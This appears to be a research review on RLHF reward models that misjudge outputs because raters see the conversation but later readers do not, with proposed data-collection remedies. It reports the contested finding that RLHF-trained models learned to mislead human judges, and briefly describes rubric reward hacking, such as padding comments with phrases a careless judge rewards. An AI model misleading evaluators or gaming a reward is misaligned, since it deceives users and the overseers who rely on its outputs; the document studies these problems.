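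Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard training process. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2026. They found in the code that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they could score only how convincing the argument sounded.

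The policy also received too little of each story, because the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to their first few hundred. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough to answer the question. In their rerun of the original experiment with the Arena reward model, the policy ended up giving the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

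They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This shows that the missing text prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. In the rerun of the original set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and Chandna and colleagues attribute this entirely to the missing text. That pattern didn't recur when they withheld the text from the newer model, so the change of model or prompts must also have mattered.

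Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen and colleagues alongside their criticism. Wen and colleagues say that they left out the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies with less computing power also cut long texts. They point out that they never told the models to deceive people or rewarded them for it, and they still maintain that the deception was unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

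The reply is only partly convincing, because a hurried person can still look up one passage in a story, as Wen and colleagues' own judges could, while the reward model couldn't look up anything. The critics tested only the Arena reward model and didn't repeat the human study. So the original finding that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers still stands, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models.

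The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The experiment had no learned reward model, so it shows what a policy learns from hasty checking but not whether a reward model would pass on the effects of that haste.

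### Which of these biases come from context mismatch?

Haste is the best explanation for why Hosking and colleagues' workers missed errors in confident text. They could have checked the facts, but that took effort. A later reader in a hurry would make the same mistake, so the bias becomes a context mismatch only if that reader learns the truth, as the shoppers did when they found out what their television lacked. Wen and colleagues' two simple tests simulate this haste.

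The preference for lists is mostly a matter of taste, since people chose lists even when the responses differed in little else. It could still cause a mismatch if a rater likes a list in the chat and the requester then pastes it into a condolence letter, but none of these studies examined where the text would be used.

People who compared texts directly didn't share the reward models' preference for jargon or length. That preference and the models' failure to account for earlier conversation more likely come from how the models generalise from their training data. Length also gained influence when researchers swapped labels at random, which raters' taste can't explain. The length penalty itself caused the overconfidence that followed.

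The experiment with the missing stories comes closest to a context mismatch, because the reward model scored answers without information needed to tell whether they were right. But there the reward model had less information than the people who used its output, so it could not identify a wrong answer. The code example is the reverse, because the rater has too much context to notice that the comment is puzzling.

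## Which changes to data collection or training would correct the mismatch?

The most direct correction is to have raters judge an artefact before they see the conversation that produced it. Developers can also give raters and reward models a description of the later reader, train a reward model for one kind of artefact, use an AI judge in place of the later reader, or learn from what people do with the output. Some evidence supports each of these methods, but no published study appears to have used any of them to correct a reward model for readers who hadn't seen the conversation. Some common ways of cleaning preference labels can make a mistake worse when raters share it.

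### Judging the artefact before the conversation

A reader-first protocol reverses the usual order of the rating screen. It builds on the naive interpretations that Stiennon and colleagues collected for summaries, and for code it could work like this:

1. The rater learns who will use the code, for example a programmer who will maintain it next year with the whole project open but without the conversation.
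2. The rater sees both versions without the conversation, answers a question the maintainer might have, and picks the better version for that person. The screen then locks the answer.
3. The rater reads the conversation and marks whether each version does what the requester asked.

The developer discards any version that fails the last check and uses the locked choice to rank the rest. This protocol is for cases where the rater knows more than the later reader.

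Suppose two versions of the code are identical except that version A contains the comment "X now set to Z as requested". The rater must say why X has the value Z and whether it is safe to change. They can learn from A only that somebody asked for the value, and they can't answer at all from B. They pick B because it doesn't refer to a request they know nothing about. The conversation then shows that both versions made the change, and the preference data record a choice for B. If the conversation also shows that an outside service rejects any value above Z, the rater can report that both versions omit this reason, and the developer can add a third version that gives it.

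The table estimates the extra work, using invented times in seconds.

| Step | Usual order | Reader first |
|---|---|---|
| Read who the later reader is | – | 10 |
| Read the two versions | 60 | 60 |
| Answer the maintainer's question | – | 40 |
| Choose a version | 20 | 20 |
| Read the conversation | 60 | 60 |
| Check that each version meets the request | – | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 220 |

Each comparison takes 57% longer under this protocol, so a budget for 10,000 ordinary comparisons would pay for about 6,400. The smaller dataset is still preferable if the ordinary comparisons favour the wrong version. A developer could also limit the protocol to comparisons that involve artefacts. If these made up a fifth of all comparisons, total rating time would rise by about 11%.

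Asking the maintainer's question matters because people can misjudge their own understanding. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well people understood short logical statements about what Python code should do, with comments of varying quality. As the title indicates, they judged poorly and were overconfident. A rater who only says a comment is clear may be making the same mistake.

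Preferences can also exaggerate differences in understanding. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, trained a model to write science news from research abstracts. People preferred its articles to those of a strong baseline system in 87% of comparisons. But readers answered 88.1% of questions correctly after reading the new model's articles and 85.5% after reading the baseline's. A small but steady advantage can win most comparisons, so a developer who saw only the preferences would probably overestimate how much more readers had learned.

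The protocol can fail in several ways. Raters who see hundreds of "as requested" comments will learn what they mean and stop reading them as a stranger would. Raters without the rest of the project may miss things the maintainer would notice, but giving them the whole project would take much more time. If the maintainer can easily find the reason in the change description, the protocol may penalise the code too harshly for omitting it.

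### Telling raters and reward models who the reader is

A cheaper change is to keep the rating screen and add a description of the reader. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding missing context to requests, such as the fact that a user asking "Is coffee good for you?" has high blood pressure. They list the intended audience among the common gaps, for example whether a text is for the general public or for experts.

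Researchers compared three pairs of models on 100 requests per pair, with three human raters for each comparison. When raters received context, the average share who sided with the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, but none of the increases was statistically significant. These raters also cited surface features such as style less often. The context may not fully explain these differences, because raters who received it first had to check whether each response met each stated requirement.

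Malaviya and colleagues report that context can change which model wins. Giving the context only to human raters changed the winner in none of the three model pairs, but also giving it to the models before they wrote changed the winner in two. With AI judges, giving it to the judges alone changed the winner in all three pairs, although one pair had been almost tied. Telling the model who will read its output may therefore help more than telling human raters, because raters then have a suitable response to choose.

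The experiment gave raters information they lacked, whereas the rater of the code comment knows too much. A note that the maintainer won't see the conversation corrects a rater who hadn't thought of the maintainer, but it doesn't make the rater forget the conversation. The business students in Camerer and colleagues' experiment couldn't set aside what they knew even when they were paid to.

A reward model can receive the same description. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose two steps: decide which context applies, then predict which output is better in that context. They prove that the reward model's error on a comparison is at most

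|Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Here c is the right context and ĉ is the one the reward model assumes. Δ_c is the true difference between the two outputs' scores in the right context, and a hat over Δ marks the reward model's estimate. The first term is the error the reward model would make even if given the right context. The second is the change in its estimate from assuming ĉ instead of c.

In the code example, the comment changes the maintainer's score by −0.5. Suppose the reward model estimates this change as −0.4 when the specified reader is a maintainer and +0.5 when it is the requester. With the maintainer as the reader, the error is 0.1. With the requester, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, which is also the actual error here. Almost all of this error comes from using the wrong reader, so modeling requesters' preferences more accurately would hardly reduce it.

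This works only if the reward model uses the context. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write a dataset in which each pair of responses appears twice, with two contexts that reverse the preference. For example, one pair of essays about pineapple on pizza appears with a context that calls for nutritional facts and again with one that calls for economics. A reward model that doesn't use the context can get only half of these comparisons right. When the context described the user's situation, an existing reward model got 75% right, and further training on such pairs raised this to 96%.

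The dataset was easy by design, and harder tests gave weaker results. When the researchers asked for deliberately bad responses, the original reward model still gave the higher score to the response people ordinarily preferred in 65% of comparisons from Arena. After the extra training, this fell to 52%, although it should have been far below half. On ordinary Arena comparisons, adding a context that GPT-4 had guessed raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was shown the user's choice before writing the context, but such a context may reveal the answer.

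Later studies found similar limits. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models picked the response that suited a described user at most 75% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen comparisons that could be settled with the right information. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave reward models examples of a user's earlier choices. The models' predictions were more accurate with examples than without, but swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some examples seldom changed the predictions. The models were apparently using something about the examples other than which response the user preferred.

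For code, a developer could include the same pair of versions in the preference data twice, labeled once for a requester reading in the chat and once for a maintainer reading a year later. The maintainer's labels would have to come from maintainers or from reader-first rating. If raters who had just read the conversation supplied both sets of labels, the reward model would learn the requester's preference as if it were the maintainer's.

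### Reward models made for one kind of artefact

Another option is to train a separate reward model that never receives the conversation. *DOCREWARD* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that scores the layout of Word documents from images of the finished pages. The researchers trained it on 117,000 pairs of documents with nearly identical text and different layouts, so it couldn't do better in training by preferring better writing.

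Most of the training pairs were labeled automatically. If a person had made one of the two documents, that one counted as better. Otherwise a language model picked the one closer to the human-made original, a method that matched experts on 92.5% of 120 pairs. For the test, three doctoral students ranked documents. The reward model agreed with their rankings 82% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5 when it also scored each document separately. In another test, the reward model chose the best of eight documents, and people preferred its choice to those of GPT-5 and random selection in 61% of comparisons.

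The guidelines for ranking documents cover margins, headings, fonts, page numbers and tables, but they don't specify a reader. Fonts and spacing should be "appropriate", but small type that suits a reference table may be useless on a notice for people with poor eyesight. The students' close agreement, with an average kappa of 0.83, shows that they applied the rules in the same way, but it doesn't show that the documents worked better for the people who would use them. The students also had the human-made original for reference, which a later reader wouldn't have.

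Because the text in each pair is the same, this reward model can't learn that a sentence is puzzling. The design could still work for code comments. A developer could collect pairs of files with identical code and different comments, and have people who see only the files choose between them.

Liu and colleagues also show how to combine such a score with a check that the output did its job. In reinforcement learning, they first scored how well the generated document reproduced the original text, and added the layout score only if this first score exceeded 0.8:

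total reward = text score + layout score, if the text score is above 0.8

total reward = text score, otherwise

The same rule could reward readable code only if the code does what the requester asked, so that good comments can't make up for a broken program.

Rubrics, which list criteria and describe what earns each score, are more flexible because a developer can write a new one for each request. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had a language model build a rubric by proposing 15 to 20 criteria, merging them into five to eight, and describing the score levels for each. They then used the same model to score responses, and the reward was the points earned divided by the points available.

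These rubrics can account for a reader, because the instructions for proposing and merging criteria say to match the request's "topic, genre, audience, tone, and scenario". But the model has to infer the audience from the request, and the judge receives only the response and the rubric, so if the rubric omits the later reader, nothing else tells the judge that there is one.

Suppose a rubric for code has six criteria worth ten points each, and one is whether the comments make sense to someone who hasn't read the conversation. A puzzling comment that loses four points on that criterion lowers the reward by 4/60, or about 0.07. Without the criterion, the comment may not lower the reward at all. Even a small difference can matter, because training compares eight responses to the same request and scales their rewards by how much they vary. If the responses are otherwise equally good, training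 favours the ones without the puzzling comment.

Four experts, who didn't know which model wrote each text, scored the smaller trained model's writing at 0.71 on average, up from 0.55 before training. On a standard writing test, the model trained with three-step rubrics scored 0.86, against 0.77 for the one trained with rubrics written in one step. This is good evidence that detailed rubrics improve writing by general standards. But the experts weren't the intended readers and they applied the test's criteria, so the result doesn't show that a model learned to write for someone without the background.

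A policy can also learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without serving its purpose. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of reward hacking as overfitting to brittle rubrics. For example, a coding model might add "This comment needs no further context" to every comment if a careless judge gave points for it.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes a way to train a reward model on stated requirements without collecting new human choices. The method removes requirements from a writing request, generates a response to the shortened request, and treats it as worse than the response to the full one. A developer could add a requirement to write for a reader who hasn't seen the conversation, then remove it in this way. These comparisons would take little work to produce, but the reward model would learn nothing from them if the model generating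 the responses wrote the same puzzling comment with or without the requirement.

### An AI judge in the later reader's place

A developer can hide the conversation from an AI judge simply by leaving it out of the input. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that helps people write long documents. One AI agent discusses the document with the writer. Another acts as an outside reviewer and reads the document and a statement of its purpose, but not the chat. In a study with 14 writers, outside readers found more storytelling and personal experience in documents written with this system than in those written with an ordinary chat assistant. But the system also guided writers through planning and drafting, so the reviewer may have had little to do with the improvement.

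Hiding the conversation from an AI judge doesn't make it read like a person. Soós and colleagues had 30 students answer questions about scientific findings before and after reading about them, then asked a language model to imitate the students. At first the model got far more questions right than the students did and never said it didn't know. Its predictions of how much people would learn were effectively uncorrelated with how much they did learn (correlation of −0.06).

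The researchers then gave the simulated reader some human limits. It took on one of several profiles based on the students, wrote a short note of what it remembered, and answered from the note instead of the article. It could answer "I don't know", and it gave a probability for each possible answer instead of always choosing the most likely one. With these changes, its overall mix of right, wrong and "don't know" answers came close to the students', but the correlation for learning rose only to 0.26.

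In a later test with other articles, the simulated reader correctly predicted which of two systems would teach people more overall. Its predictions for individual topics were again only weakly related to people's results. Such a judge could therefore help a developer choose between two ways of training a model, but it would be a poor source of labels for the individual comparisons that a reward model learns from. The researchers used it to select training articles, and the resulting model taught readers slightly more than the baseline by one of two measures. The baseline had no such training, so the benefit may have come from the extra training rather than the selection.

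An AI model can also misjudge what suits a particular audience. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to edit summaries for children watching television. GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o's were easier to read according to a standard formula, but they lacked the informal style that people thought children would like. The researchers had only 30 people's work left after excluding those who had rushed or left the first summary unchanged. The human editors were adults, so we don't know which versions children would have preferred.

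Evidence about code is also discouraging, though it comes from older models. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared five models with nine people on about 1,200 short descriptions of what functions do, and found that even the best model often misjudged their quality. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reviews earlier work in which AI judges came close to people on translations between programming languages but did worse on descriptions of code. Newer models may judge better, but they may also be better at guessing what happened in a missing conversation, which would make them less like a maintainer who is confused without it.

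Researchers already train on simulated readers in other fields. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a model that rewrites explanations of fact-checks for different readers and learns from preferences that language models generate for each reader's profile. This avoids the cost of collecting human preferences at scale, but the rewriting model will learn any mistakes the simulated readers make.

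It would be safer to test whether an AI judge can answer questions about the file than to ask it which version is better. One model, with access to the conversation, could write the questions, such as why X has the value Z. A second model would try to answer them from the file alone, with "I don't know" as an option. It should be able to answer correctly if a comment gives the reason, but not if the comment only says "as requested". Researchers would still need to check that versions that help the AI also help human maintainers.

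### Learning from what people do with the output

Later readers also leave evidence of what they think. A maintainer may delete a comment, rewrite it, undo the whole change, or say the comment was unhelpful. These signals come from the actual reader, during real use and after enough time has passed, so in principle they could correct every form of mismatch.

Signals from later readers, such as deleted comments, are rare and arrive late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintainers delete 6% of puzzling comments within a year and 4% of useful ones. A developer would need about 1,900 comments of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would have to wait a year for the result. By then, the model that wrote the comments might no longer be in use.

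People may also change a text for reasons other than its quality. In Gröner and Chiou's study, participants rated how appropriate each summary was before editing it. They tended to edit highly rated summaries less, but the correlation between rating and amount of editing was modest (−0.32). In one group, everyone seemed to edit mainly by cutting sentences, and the researchers saw signs of fatigue. Similarly, a comment may stay in a file because it is useful, or because nobody has read it or bothered to remove it.

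Other differences can hide the effect of the comments. Programmers undo changes more often in some projects than in others, and the changes with the most comments may also be the hardest.

Giving the reward model more information about such differences can worsen the language model trained against it. *KARMA* (2026) describes a reward model trained on Reddit users' reactions to posts. It predicted reactions better when its input included which forum each post came from and when it appeared, but a language model trained against this version did worse than before. The reward model may have become better at predicting popularity on Reddit without becoming better at recognising a good reply.

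Random assignment would control for confounding more reliably. With the project's consent, a developer could randomly keep or remove comments such as "X now set to Z as requested" in code changes, so that the two groups of changes would otherwise differ only by chance. The developer could then measure how long maintainers' next edits take and how many mistakes they make. Because the developer would still have to wait for those edits, this method is better for checking another remedy than for producing most of the training data.

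### More raters, filtering and noise-robust training

The usual ways of improving preference data are designed for random mistakes. Adding raters, for example, does not remove a mistake that raters share, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Discarding labels as unreliable because they disagree with the majority can strengthen the majority's mistake. Suppose 62% of raters choose the code with the comment, and a developer's filter removes half of the choices for the version without it. The commented version's share of the remaining labels rises to 77%. The labels are now more consistent, but the developer has discarded many of the choices that agreed with later readers.

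A noise-robust loss, which changes the training objective to allow for wrong labels, can have a similar effect. In a simple version, the developer estimates that a share e of labels are flipped at random and trains the reward model to predict the recorded choice with this formula:

P(rater's label favours A) = (1 − e) × σ(d) + e × (1 − σ(d))

As before, d is A's score minus B's, and σ turns it into a probability. The first term covers correct labels for A, and the second covers labels that should have favoured B. If a share s of the recorded labels favours A, the best-fitting probability is

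σ(d) = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

This works well when the assumption is true. In the earlier example, flipping a fifth of later readers' labels raised the commented version's share from 38% to 43%. The formula gives (0.43 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 38%, which is the correct share.

Now suppose the raters judge as the requester, so 62% favour the commented version, and the developer makes the same correction. The formula gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 70%, and the learned score difference rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. In the earlier training example, with β at 0.1, the comment would then appear in more than 99% of outputs instead of 89%. The correction treats the minority's choices as partly accidental, but here those choices matched what later readers want.

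Extra labels or a robust loss can still reduce the effect of random mistakes once the labels come from the right context, because reader-first raters will also misread code and lose concentration.

### How the remedies compare

The remedies differ in cost, and several of them depend on labels that only reader-first rating or real use can provide.

| Remedy | Mismatch it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
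|---|---|---|---|
| Reader-first rating | Rater knows more than the later reader | Related summary ratings, with no controlled test of the order | About 57% more rater time in the invented example |
| Describing the reader to raters | Rater has the wrong reader in mind, or none | Small, uncertain gains in human agreement | A few seconds per comparison |
| Describing the reader to the reward model | One score has to serve different readers | Large gains on artificial data, small gains on real choices | New labels for each kind of reader |
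| Reward model for one artefact | Conversation influences the score | Good results for document layout, with no reader named | A new dataset for each kind of artefact |
| Rubrics | Raters' general instructions omit the reader | Better writing according to experts who weren't the intended readers | AI computation, plus checks for missing criteria |
| AI judge without the conversation | Rater knows more than the later reader | Predicts overall results better than individual ones | Low per judgement, but needs testing on real readers |
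| Feedback from use | Any, including judging too early | Edits only loosely track quality, and better prediction can produce a worse model | Long delays and large samples |
| More raters, filtering and robust losses | None, since they treat random label error | Arithmetic shows that a shared mistake stays or grows | Extra labels or computation |
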